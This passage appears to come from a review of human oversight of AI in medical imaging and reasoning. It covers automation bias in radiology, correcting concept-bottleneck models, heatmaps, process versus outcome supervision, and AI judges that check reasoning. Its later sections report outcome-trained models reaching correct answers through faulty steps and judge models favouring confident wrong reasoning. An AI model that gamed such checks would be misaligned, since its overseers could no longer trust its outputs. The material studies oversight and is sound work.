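However, the radiologists who read the images first revised only 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses, equal to about 5% of the number on which they and the AI disagreed. They also asked for help less often. When they had marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 6% of cases, compared with 11% for the radiologists who saw the image and the AI's answer together. For critical findings, the figures were 9% and 22%. These rates are rough because some radiologists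 never asked for a second opinion, but they suggest that people who have committed to an answer tend to dismiss a machine's conflicting answer.

### Mammograms with shifted categories

The Milan experiment in which readers followed wrong advice about a third of the time also compared the two orders. Pesapane and his co-workers published it in *European Radiology* in 2026. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammography examinations in three rounds at least a month apart. They read first without AI, then with AI, and then with AI and saliency heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's suggested categories by one step, making them wrong but still plausible.

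In some cases the radiologists saw the suggestion before deciding. In others they recorded a reading before seeing it, and the researchers counted how often the radiologists switched from a correct reading to the wrong suggestion.

| | Wrong suggestion shown first | Correct first reading abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) |
| AI with heatmaps | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

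Reading the image first made almost no difference, but with 180 readings in each order, the true difference could plausibly be ten percentage points. The two columns also count different things. The left column is inflated because some radiologists who saw a wrong suggestion first would have chosen that category anyway. The right column's total seems to include readings that were wrong from the start, so the share of correct readings that radiologists abandoned is probably somewhat above 34%.

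The heatmaps roughly halved both rates. But the heatmap round came last, so the radiologists were seeing the same mammograms for the third time and had more practice with the AI. The effect may also be smaller than the raw counts suggest. For suggestions shown first, the counts imply that heatmaps cut the odds of following a wrong one by 62%, whereas the researchers' adjusted model puts the reduction at 44%. (Other experiments have found that explanations can make people follow wrong advice more.)

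Experience helped only somewhat. Without heatmaps, the least experienced pair abandoned a correct reading in 38.3% of cases, and the most experienced pair did so in 28.3%. As in the Nottingham experiment, cancers and AI errors were far more common than they are in a clinic.

### Why one group held firm and the other gave way

The veterinary radiologists almost never revised their readings, while the Milan radiologists gave up a correct reading a third of the time. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. A radiologist who has chosen category 3 can move to category 4 without feeling badly mistaken, but a finding on a dog's X-ray is either present or absent. About half of the flags on the X-rays were false alarms, which gave the veterinary radiologists good reason to ignore them. They also had 1,320 decisions to make, and reopening one took effort.

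How often people switch to the AI's answer also depends on how confident they were in their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyses 206 answers to visual puzzles in which a person's recorded first answer differed from the AI's. The least confident people switched 81.8% of the time, and the most confident 35.9%.

Both results make sense if recording an answer makes people less inclined to follow the machine in general, without helping them recognise when it is wrong. A radiologist who is sure of a reading will keep it, but one who hesitated between two categories may switch when the machine gives the other one, even if the first choice was correct.

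Revising a reading after seeing the AI's answer can also improve it. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, had ten radiology residents read 112 mammography examinations alone and then, four weeks later, reconsider their readings with an AI's output. The residents changed 9.7% of their categories. They rated as suspicious 82.3% of the breasts that two experts considered suspicious, up from 72.0%. No group took a second look without AI, so some of the improvement may come from looking twice.

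### When the machine is the better reader

Average accuracy gives little support for having the person read the image first. In *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues, 2018), three radiologists assessed 500 breast ultrasound cases. They rated each case without the AI's score, then again after seeing it. At least four weeks later, they rated most of the cases with the image and score shown together.

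Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, ran two experiments with simulated AI advice. In one, 12 radiologists read 240 knee MRI scans. In the other, 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Everett's trial tested both orders on 70 physicians who diagnosed written cases.

| Experiment | People alone | AI alone | AI's answer visible from the start | Person first |
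|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues, dog X-rays | about 90% | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Barinov and colleagues, breast ultrasound (area under the curve) | 0.73–0.76 | 0.86 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.77–0.79 |
| Cabitza and colleagues, knee MRI without heatmaps | 77–81% | 80% | 81–85% | 84–85% |
| Cabitza and colleagues, ECGs without explanations | 45–66% | 70% | 82–83% | 63–68% |
| Everett and colleagues, written cases | 75% | 87–90% | 85% | 82% |

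Reading the image first did no harm on the knee scans, where people and the AI were about equally accurate. In the other experiments the AI was better, and people did at least slightly worse when they went first. We would expect this if going first makes people more stubborn. When a person and the machine disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. If the machine is right in more than half of those cases, people who keep their own answers will be less accurate on average than if they switched.

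However, the large gaps come from weak comparisons. Barinov's radiologists all did the person-first round before the second round, so practice may have helped them later. Some of the researchers also worked for Koios Medical, which sells this kind of software. The ECG readers who saw the AI's answer from the start outscored both the AI and the unaided readers by a wide margin, but they never gave an unaided answer, so nobody can check whether they were simply better readers. In Everett's trial, the overall difference could be due to chance, although physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps.

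Average accuracy also counts a needless recall the same as a missed cancer. When a radiologist finds a cancer that the system misses, the finding appears only in the unaided reading.

### How jurors judge one reading or two

Reading the image first also affects who gets the blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the psychologist Michael Bernstein and his co-workers presented 282 people with an invented lawsuit. An AI had correctly flagged the brain scan of a patient with stroke symptoms as abnormal. The radiologist saw no bleeding, so the patient received a drug that makes bleeding worse and suffered permanent brain damage.

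When the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's flag visible, 75% of mock jurors (106 of 142) sided with the patient. The share was 53% (74 of 140) when the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that the lower figure is close to the result for a radiologist who used no AI.

The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the experiment can't show whether reading twice prevents mistakes. But a radiologist with a recorded first reading might feel freer to disagree with AI. Two of Kim's radiologists described pressure to follow up AI findings they doubted. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that fear of blame discourages radiologists from disagreeing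 with AI, and that patients then undergo unnecessary tests.

The record could also count against the radiologist. A radiologist who found the bleeding before seeing the AI's result, then dropped the finding because the AI detected nothing, would leave written proof of the error. The mock jurors did not consider such a case, or one in which the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleeding from the start.

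### The cost of reading every image

A person who reads the image before seeing the AI's answer has to read every case in full. Fogliato's radiologists took about as long in either order, averaging about 190 seconds per X-ray, but both groups had to decide on all 33 findings, so neither could use the AI to skip work. Kim's readers started from the AI's marks and saved about a quarter of their time. They would have lost that saving if they had first read each scan unaided.

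A service that bought AI to save its radiologists' time would lose most or all of that saving if they read each image before seeing the AI's answer. In an interview for AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says each practice has to weigh the longer reading time against the lower legal risk. Radiologists may also resist. Those in Fogliato's experiment found the AI useful for 36% of images when they saw its answer alongside the image, but for only 17% when they had already read the image themselves.

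A service can save some of this effort by calling in another person only for disagreements. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, analyse a rule for yes-or-no decisions. A person and an AI decide independently, their shared answer stands if they agree, and a second person breaks the tie if they don't. If each person is right with probability $h$, the AI is right with probability $m$, and their errors are unrelated, the rule is right with probability

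$$hm + h\,[\,h(1-m) + m(1-h)\,].$$

The bracketed term is the chance that the first person and the AI disagree. With $h$ and $m$ both at 80%, they disagree on 32% of cases and the final answer is right 89.6% of the time. A majority vote of three people would be equally accurate, but it would take 232 human decisions per 100 cases instead of 132, even if the third person voted only to break ties.

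Berger and colleagues also applied the rule to six existing sets of human and AI decisions, including two on skin cancer. It needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions than a majority vote and was up to 10 percentage points more accurate. It also avoids the problem found in Milan, because the first reader has no chance to abandon a correct reading. That reader still has to read every case, so the rule reduces only the work of extra readers. This matters most to services that already have two people read each mammogram.

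### Choosing which cases to read first

To reduce the number of first readings as well, a service has to choose cases before anyone has looked at them. It could reserve the person-first order for high-stakes findings, but in Fogliato's experiment the order barely mattered for those. Radiologists marked 67% of flagged critical findings when they saw the image and the AI's answer together, and 65% when they read the image first. For other findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have looked carefully for dangerous conditions whatever the AI showed. However, the researchers made this comparison only after seeing their results, and the Nottingham readers overlooked cancers, which are also highly critical findings.

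Fogliato and colleagues also suggest using the AI's confidence to set the order, so that people read the image before seeing the AI's answer when the AI is least certain. This would catch some borderline errors but not the cancers that the AI confidently overlooks. If the software hid its answer only in uncertain cases, the radiologist would also know from the missing answer that the AI was uncertain. Hiding the answer in some randomly chosen cases as well would reduce both problems.

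Cabitza and colleagues found better results when the AI's answer came first, but they recommend the person-first order when a hospital starts using AI and at regular intervals afterwards. The recorded readings let the hospital see how often the AI changes people's minds, whether the changes are for the better, and whether unaided skills are declining. Hiding the AI's answer in one case in twenty would protect few patients directly, but it would show how often radiologists still see something the AI missed.

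## Can people correct a system through its intermediate representations?

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system from DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London that uses a three-dimensional scan of the retina to assess how urgently a patient needs specialist care. A mapping network labels every point of the scan with one of 15 classes, which cover healthy tissue, signs of disease and faults in the image. A clinician can look at the resulting tissue map, which is the only input to a referral network that recommends one of four options, from urgent referral to observation.

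The system gave the wrong referral for 5.5% of 997 patients. The two best retina specialists, working from the same scans, were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%. De Fauw and colleagues also trained a single network to go straight from scan to referral. Its error rate was also 5.5%, so using the intermediate map did not reduce accuracy.

When the researchers tried scans from another manufacturer's device, the error rate rose to 46.6%, and the maps showed why. The mapping network had marked extra retinal layers in the unfamiliar images, and the system's five separately trained copies of this network produced very different maps of the same scan. The researchers retrained the mapping network with 152 labelled scans from the new device and left the referral network unchanged. The system then made 4 errors in 116 cases (3.4%).

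This is good evidence that a readable middle stage helps engineers find the faulty part of a system. It is weaker evidence that people can use that stage to correct one patient's result. Clinicians could inspect the map in a viewer, but the researchers didn't test whether this helped them catch wrong referrals, or whether redrawing part of a map improved referrals. Redrawing would also be slow. Even for the training data, people labelled only about three of the 128 slices in each scan.

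A full map has one advantage over marks on an image because it labels every point. Fluid that the system missed appears under the wrong label instead of being left unmarked, though the clinician still has to look at that spot to notice the error.

### Replacing a named feature

A list of named features is much quicker to edit than a map. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) studies such edits in models that compute named features $c = g(x)$ and then a conclusion $y = f(c)$. A person replaces a predicted feature with the value they believe is right, and the software recomputes $y$.

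Suppose a mammography model uses only two features of a mass: whether it is spiculated and whether it is denser than normal breast tissue. It gives each a value between 0 and 1 and computes

$$\text{score} = -2 + 3\,(\text{spiculated}) + 2\,(\text{dense}), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{score}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of cancer. The model predicts 0.2 for "spiculated" and 0.9 for "dense". The score is 0.4 and the probability is 0.60, so with a threshold of 0.5 the system recalls the woman. A radiologist looks at the mass, sees no radiating lines and sets "spiculated" to 0. The score falls to −0.2 and the probability to 0.45, which reverses the decision. The radiologist only had to judge the edge of the mass, and the model did the rest.

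Koh and colleagues tested this on knee X-rays, where a model graded arthritis from ten features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. Correcting two of the ten reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Software, not a person, made these corrections by replacing each prediction with the value that radiologists had already recorded. Radiologists also use these features to grade arthritis, so correct features make a correct grade much more likely. The look of a mass predicts its biopsy result much less reliably.

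Other simulations may overstate the benefit of human correction for a different reason. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the feature list with a written caption, which a separate text classifier reads. Adding one correct feature to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the categories that the system most often got wrong. However, the researchers picked this feature from those most typical of the right answer, which a person couldn't do without already knowing the answer.

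### What people did with the sliders

*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, but very few researchers have had people correct the concepts these models predict. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) describe their two experiments in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* as the first to have people do this in a joint human-machine task.

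In one study, 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology each decided whether ten photographs showed melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A model gave its answer for each photograph, which was right for seven of the ten, along with scores for its 22 features. The clinicians could change any score with a slider and watch the answer update. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

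Seven clinicians used the sliders, making 93 edits across 32 of the 120 diagnoses. Only 14 edits changed the model's answer. About half looked like attempts to correct an error, and the rest looked more like experiments, in which the clinician chose a middling value or moved the same slider repeatedly. Clinicians who used the sliders diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. With so few people, the true difference could be around ten points in either direction.

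In the other experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack, 14 of them with a model's advice. The model recommended a move based on features such as the total of the player's cards. One version recommended the right move in 98.9% of test cases. The other was right in 81.3%, because the researchers had trained it on aces and sevens with a different design. Some players saw only the recommendation, some also saw the features, and 52 could edit the features, which 23 of them did.

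Players agreed with the model more often when they edited features, choosing its move 86.7% of the time compared with 77.1% when they didn't edit. The 86.7% is somewhat inflated because it counts a match with any answer the model gave while the player was moving the sliders. If only the model's final answer counts, the figure is 83.3%.

The clinicians showed the opposite pattern. They agreed with the model's original answer in 65.6% of the diagnoses where they made edits and 81.8% of those where they didn't. Furby and colleagues suggest that the sliders helped clinicians match their trust to the model's accuracy, which was 70%. But a clinician who already disagrees with the model has more reason to use the sliders, so disagreement may have prompted the edits.

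In both experiments, people who edited features were not significantly more accurate than those who didn't. Just seeing the features did help the blackjack players. With the better model, they made the right move 91.0% of the time when they saw the features and 84.6% when they saw only the recommendation. With the worse model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%.

Edits often made the features more accurate without making the model's answer more accurate. Furby and colleagues think the models weighted the features differently than people would. The most encouraging result came from the model that misread cards. Among players who had sliders but no heatmaps, those who edited its features were right 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who didn't. That difference could be due to chance, but it makes sense because the model had learned the rules well and only misread the cards, which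 feature edits can fix. Correcting the features won't help much when the fault is in how the model combines them.

People can also correct features well when they know the subject better than anyone else. Furby and colleagues cite an experiment by Mysore and colleagues in which a recommender system's document suggestions became 20% to 47% more accurate after people edited the topics it used to choose them. People know their own interests better than most doctors know the edge of a blurred mass.

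### Choosing which features to check

A long feature list takes time to check. The bird photographs that many of these researchers use come with 312 yes-or-no features. At ten seconds per feature, checking one photograph would take 52 minutes. Furby and colleagues cite a finding that people prefer to see no more than 32 features.

One remedy is to check only the features that matter most. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) sets a limit on how many features a person may correct and chooses those most likely to change the prediction. In the mammogram example, a radiologist with time for only one feature could compare the possible results:

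| Feature to check | Model's value | Probability of cancer if absent | Probability of cancer if present | Chance that the check reverses the recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiculated | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 80% |
| Dense | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 10% |

The last column treats the model's values as reliable probabilities. On that assumption, the radiologist should check "spiculated", because there is an 80% chance that it is absent and the recall will be reversed. But the model's own confidence guides the search, so a feature it was confident but wrong about would fall to the bottom of the list.

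Another remedy is to pass each correction on to related features. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, cite Singhi and colleagues (2024) among researchers who do this. If a radiologist confirms that a mass is spiculated, for example, the software could also raise its value for "irregular shape". This saves a second check, though a mistaken edit would spread in the same way.

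A designer could also use nested feature sets, training the model to answer from its five most useful features, then from ten that include those five, and so on. A service could check the short list in routine cases and the longer one in difficult ones. The short list would need enough information for a good answer, and Knab and colleagues describe finding a set that is both sufficient and small as one of the field's main challenges.

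All these methods require a model with named features. Engineers can try to add such features to an ordinary network with a probe, a small model that predicts a feature from the network's activations. To correct a feature, the software would look for a small change to the activations that makes the probe give the right value, then run the rest of the network with the changed activations.

Probes are less reliable than a built-in feature layer. In Koh and colleagues' tests on bird photos, probes got about 9% of the features wrong, compared with 3% for concept bottleneck models. Koh and colleagues also point out that even an accurate probe doesn't show how to change one feature alone. The same activations may carry information about several features, so an edit meant to remove "spiculated" might also change the network's representation of the mass's size.

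### When a correct edit makes the answer worse

Even in a model with a built-in feature layer, a value can carry more information than its name suggests. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms of this leakage. The value for one feature can contain information about another feature, or about the final answer. The second form occurs when

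$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

where $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's value for a feature, $C_i$ is the true feature, $Y$ is the correct answer, and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Leakage arises because training rewards correct answers and the feature list is usually incomplete. If an important sign isn't on the list, the model can encode it in small differences between the values of listed features, such as between 0.1 and 0.2 for "spiculated".

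Suppose the mammogram model has no feature for distorted tissue around a mass but has learned to raise "spiculated" to 0.2 when the tissue looks distorted. The woman has distorted tissue and cancer. The radiologist correctly sees no radiating lines and sets "spiculated" to 0. As before, the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.45, but now the edit has erased the model's only record of the distortion, and the system sends her home. The radiologist can't see this loss on the screen. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) also explains that correct edits can do harm because overwriting the value destroys extra information that the model relied on.

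Koh and colleagues produced such a model when they trained it mainly to grade arthritis correctly and gave little weight to whether its features were right. Replacing its features with the true values slightly increased its error. Corrections helped most when they trained $f$ separately on true feature values, which contain no hidden information for it to learn from. But before any corrections, this version misidentified 24.0% of the birds, compared with 19.9% when both parts were trained together and 17.5% for an ordinary network.

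Because of this drawback, Espinosa Zarlenga argues against trying to eliminate leakage. A model with no feature for scales will struggle to recognise reptiles unless it can use information outside its list of features. He proposes allowing leakage but also training the model to answer well when all its features have their true values.

Verghese and colleagues object that people rarely correct every feature. They trained models in this way on sets of 50 bird features, then simulated correcting the features one at a time in 512 random orders. In 91.2% of cases, the average loss (a penalty for wrong or uncertain answers) was at some point higher than with no corrections. Once all 50 features were correct, the models did slightly better than at the start.

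Partial corrections can do harm even without leakage, because errors sometimes cancel out. Suppose a woman has a spiculated mass that isn't dense, and the model predicts 0.6 for "spiculated" and 0.9 for "dense". The system estimates a 0.83 probability of cancer and rightly recalls her. If the radiologist corrects only "dense", to 0, the estimate falls to 0.45 and the system sends her home. If the radiologist also corrects "spiculated" to 1, the estimate rises to 0.73 and the system recalls her.

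Verghese and colleagues reduced the problem by penalizing models during training whenever one more correction made the answer worse. The share of correction orders in which at least one correction made the answer worse fell from 91.2% to 51.4%, and the models still identified about 78% of the birds correctly.

The 91.2% sounds worse than it is, because the average loss at the worst point was only 0.0054 higher than with no corrections. The new training reduced that increase to 0.0004. Neither loss figure shows how many birds the models misidentified because of a correction. All the models had a bypass, a channel that carries unnamed information from the image to the conclusion and doesn't change when a person edits a feature. Strict bottlenecks, which have no bypass, may behave differently. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) trains models to leak less information, and in its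 simulations accuracy rose with each additional group of corrected features.

Still, an organisation that wants its staff to edit features should test the edits they are likely to make. A test that corrects every feature at once could miss the harm from correcting only two or three.

### Heatmaps

Some systems show a saliency heatmap instead of features. The heatmap looks a little like the tissue map from the eye scans, but no later stage uses it, so a radiologist who erased a red patch from it would not change the system's answer. The heatmap can only help a person decide whether to accept that answer.

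*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a biased AI's mistakes. Clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases, sometimes with the help of an AI. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. *Study: AI model explanations fail to combat bias* (Belli, 2023) reports that there were 457 clinicians and that half of them saw image-based explanations with the AI's answers. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives 572 participants.

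Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Biased predictions lowered this to 61.7%. When explanations accompanied the biased predictions, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not significantly higher. The explanations should have been a strong warning because, as University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports, they showed the AI using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. When the AI was not biased, clinicians who saw its predictions and explanations were 4.4 points more accurate than without AI.

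This result conflicts with *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, a Milan experiment by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues in which heatmaps roughly halved how often radiologists followed wrong suggestions. The participants may explain part of the difference. Those in Milan were breast radiologists, who know where on a mammogram to expect disease and could tell when a heatmap pointed to the wrong place. Jabbour and colleagues tested hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who don't read images for a living.

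The errors in the two studies also differed. If the Milan heatmaps still came from the unaltered model, they may have contradicted the category that the researchers had shifted and so revealed the error. In the American experiment, the same biased model produced both the prediction and the explanation, so the two agreed, and clinicians had to notice that both were wrong.

The American experiment is much stronger evidence because it had hundreds of participants and compared separate groups with and without explanations. The Milan study had six radiologists, who all saw the heatmaps last. Heatmaps might still help specialists, but a service shouldn't count on them to protect its staff from a biased model.

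Other experiments also give little reason to rely on heatmaps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The heatmap's added gain was not statistically significant, even though the neurosurgeons again used it last, after they had practised.

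In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 94 radiographers and students with an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations. Participants gave a diagnosis, saw a heatmap and could change their answer, then saw the AI's diagnosis. The feedback generally made them more accurate, but not when the AI was wrong, which is when a check on the system matters most.

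People could also act on what a heatmap shows if the system let them choose which part of the image it uses. Furby and colleagues cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues (2024) that tried this with image labelling. Participants' accuracy was about 73% both when they could direct the model's attention and when they saw only its fixed predictions. They often agreed with the model even when it was wrong.

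## Is it better to check reasoning steps than final answers?

A written chain of thought gives a reviewer more to check than a heatmap does, because each step is a claim that is either right or wrong. Most research on checking steps comes from training language models to do mathematics. People label either the model's final answer alone (outcome supervision) or each step (process supervision), and software turns the labels into a training signal.

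### How labels become a training signal

Both methods usually start by training a reward model, a second model that scores solutions. Suppose a model solves a problem in four steps and gets the wrong answer because of a mistake in step 3. The outcome label is "wrong", and the reward model has to learn from many such examples what wrong solutions have in common. The process labels are "right, right, wrong", and the labeller can stop there because step 4 builds on the mistake.

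A reward model trained on step labels estimates the probability $p_t$ that step $t$ is correct. One way to score a solution with $T$ steps is to multiply these probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

If four steps each score 0.95, multiplying them gives the solution a score of 0.81. If the third step's score drops to 0.2, the solution's score falls to 0.17. Developers can generate many solutions and keep the one with the highest score, or use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

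Outcome labels take almost no effort to produce when there is an answer key, because software can check each answer against it. But a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still gets full credit.

### Two experiments on mathematics problems

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They found that outcome labels did nearly as well as process supervision at getting final answers right on grade-school word problems. They trained one model on its own solutions that reached the right final answer, and another to imitate solutions written by people, which they counted as process supervision because it teaches every step. The first model got 23.5% of final answers wrong and the second 22.3%. When a reward model trained on outcome labels helped choose among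 96 attempts at each problem, the error rates fell to 16.6% and 14.8%.

The models differed more in their reasoning. Annotators examined 200 solutions with correct answers from each model and looked for wrong steps. With the reward model's help, 12.4% of the outcome-trained model's solutions with correct answers contained at least one wrong step, compared with 4.4% for the model that imitated people. These figures are rough because annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if both annotators had to find an error, and 22.8% if only one did.

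Uesato and colleagues also collected 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions and trained a second reward model on them. Using it instead of the first to choose among the imitating model's attempts reduced wrong answers only from 14.8% to 14.1%, and faulty reasoning from 4.4% to 3.5%. The first reward model, trained on outcomes, had apparently learned to recognise good steps without step labels, since its scores agreed more with the step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. This may be true only of such simple problems.

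A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used harder problems and far more labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collecting about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. The labellers knew the correct final answer but did not see a worked solution. Most of the solutions they received had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, because these showed where the model was mistaken. A simulation suggested that labelling solutions chosen this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling randomly chosen ones.

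The reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat a reward model trained on final answers and a majority vote among the solutions, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers and 61.3% for the majority vote.

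The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers ran a fairer comparison on a smaller scale. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with either step labels or outcome labels, using the large step-trained model in place of human labellers. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Part of their advantage over models trained with an answer key arose because the key marks a solution correct even if it reached the right answer by luck. But they also did better than models trained on the large model's judgements of whole solutions, which could mark down lucky ones.

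Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier result to scale. A few step labels do about as well as many outcome labels, and many step labels do better. The difficulty of the problems probably matters too. Most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake, so labeling an attempt "wrong" adds little information, while the position of the first mistake is useful.

### What replaced hand-labelled steps

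People rarely label steps at this scale now, because software can do much of the work. Math-Shepherd, a method described in *LeanPRM* (2026), estimates the quality of a step by having a model finish the solution many times from that step and counting how often the answer is right. If eight of ten continuations succeed after step 2 but only one of ten after step 3, step 3 is probably wrong. A later method, OmegaPRM, uses tree search to do this on a larger scale. *LeanPRM* itself takes step labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

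Researchers have extended automatic labelling to problems with images. *MM-PRM* (2025) does so for visual mathematics, and *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) presents about 1.1 million process labels made without human annotators. Many other projects skip step labels and reward only correct answers.

Automatic labels have limits. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), reward models that score steps typically do poorly on problems harder than those they were trained on, and general language models prompted to criticise each step do better. Scoring a step by whether sampled continuations reach the right answer has the same weakness as outcome labels, because a false step that doesn't harm the answer gets a good score. A proof checker avoids this problem, but it can only confirm that a conclusion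 follows from its premises, not that a premise matches a picture.

### When the first step is a perception

Suppose a bar chart shows that a clinic recalled 450 women in March and 500 in April. The clinic audits its readings whenever recalls rise by more than 20% in a month. A model looks at the chart and writes four steps:

| Step | What the model writes | Does it follow from the earlier steps? | Is it true? |
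|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chart shows 400 recalls in March and 500 in April | There are none | No, March had 450 |
| 2 | Recalls rose by 100 | Yes | No, by 50 |
| 3 | This is a rise of 25% | Yes | No, 11% |
| 4 | The rise exceeds 20%, so the clinic needs an audit | Yes | No |

Someone who reads only the text can confirm that steps 2 to 4 each follow from the previous step and still miss the error. Only checking step 1 against the March bar would catch it, and that takes a few seconds.

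Suppose the model misreads the scale and writes 45 and 50 instead. The rise is still 11%, so the model correctly concludes that no audit is needed. This solution would earn a positive outcome label and pass a text-only check of its steps. The misreading would matter only if someone asked how many women the clinic had recalled.

The labellers in the two mathematics experiments didn't face this difficulty, because the whole problem was in the text. It is common with images. Perception accounts for more than half of the errors on everyday images. *A Survey of Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that errors in reading a diagram carry through to later steps, while most evaluations check only final answers.

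Software can partly test the first step by hiding the image. In *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model write its observations separately from its reasoning. They then gave a second, text-only model the question and the observations, but not the image. If the second model answered correctly, the training rewarded the first model for its observations. If the observations passed this test but the first model's own answer was wrong, the training attributed the error mostly to its reasoning.

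This test agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 86% of 979 cases. But the annotators, like the software, judged whether the observations were enough to reach the right answer, not whether they were true, so the misreading "45 and 50" would pass. The reward still appears to have improved perception. Without it, the trained model scored 6.9 points lower on a test of fine visual detail and between 4 and 5 points lower on two other perception tests. Scores on three reasoning tests changed by less than a point.

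### Can models find the faulty step?

A model that can see the image could check the first step itself. *MMErroR*, the benchmark on identifying types of error, tests something close to this. Its 1,997 chains of reasoning about images each contain exactly one mistake, which GPT-5 planted and human experts checked. About a third of the mistakes are visual misreadings, and the rest are misused knowledge, misunderstood questions and faulty logic.

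*MMErroR* reports that the best of 12 models, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, named the right type of error in 66.7% of cases when told that the reasoning contained an error. When it could also answer "no error", it was right in 61.4%. Human experts scored between 76% and 90%, and random guessing scored 23%. These models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may be closer to the experts. Every reasoning chain contains an error, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model would raise a false alarm.

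One of its results counts against using models to check each other. When models answered the original questions themselves, they did better on those whose planted errors they had diagnosed correctly. A model is therefore likely to be a poor checker on the questions it would get wrong itself, which are often the ones where it most needs checking.

Comparing two reasoning chains is much easier than judging one. In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) built part of their benchmark by taking fairly easy visual questions and planting a mistake in the reasoning while keeping the correct answer. A judge model saw the clean and the faulty chain and had to pick the better one. When the mistake was a misreading of the image, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the clean chain 99% of the time, while some small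 models picked it only about 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A reviewer in practice has no clean version for comparison, so the 99% overstates how many such errors a model would catch.

The judges did much worse when choosing between a bare correct answer and a detailed chain of reasoning that led to a wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the correct answer in only 23% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 4%. Chen and colleagues see this as a bias towards structured reasoning. But they built these cases from questions that all of their answering models, including these two, had got wrong, so the judges may simply have agreed with the wrong answer.

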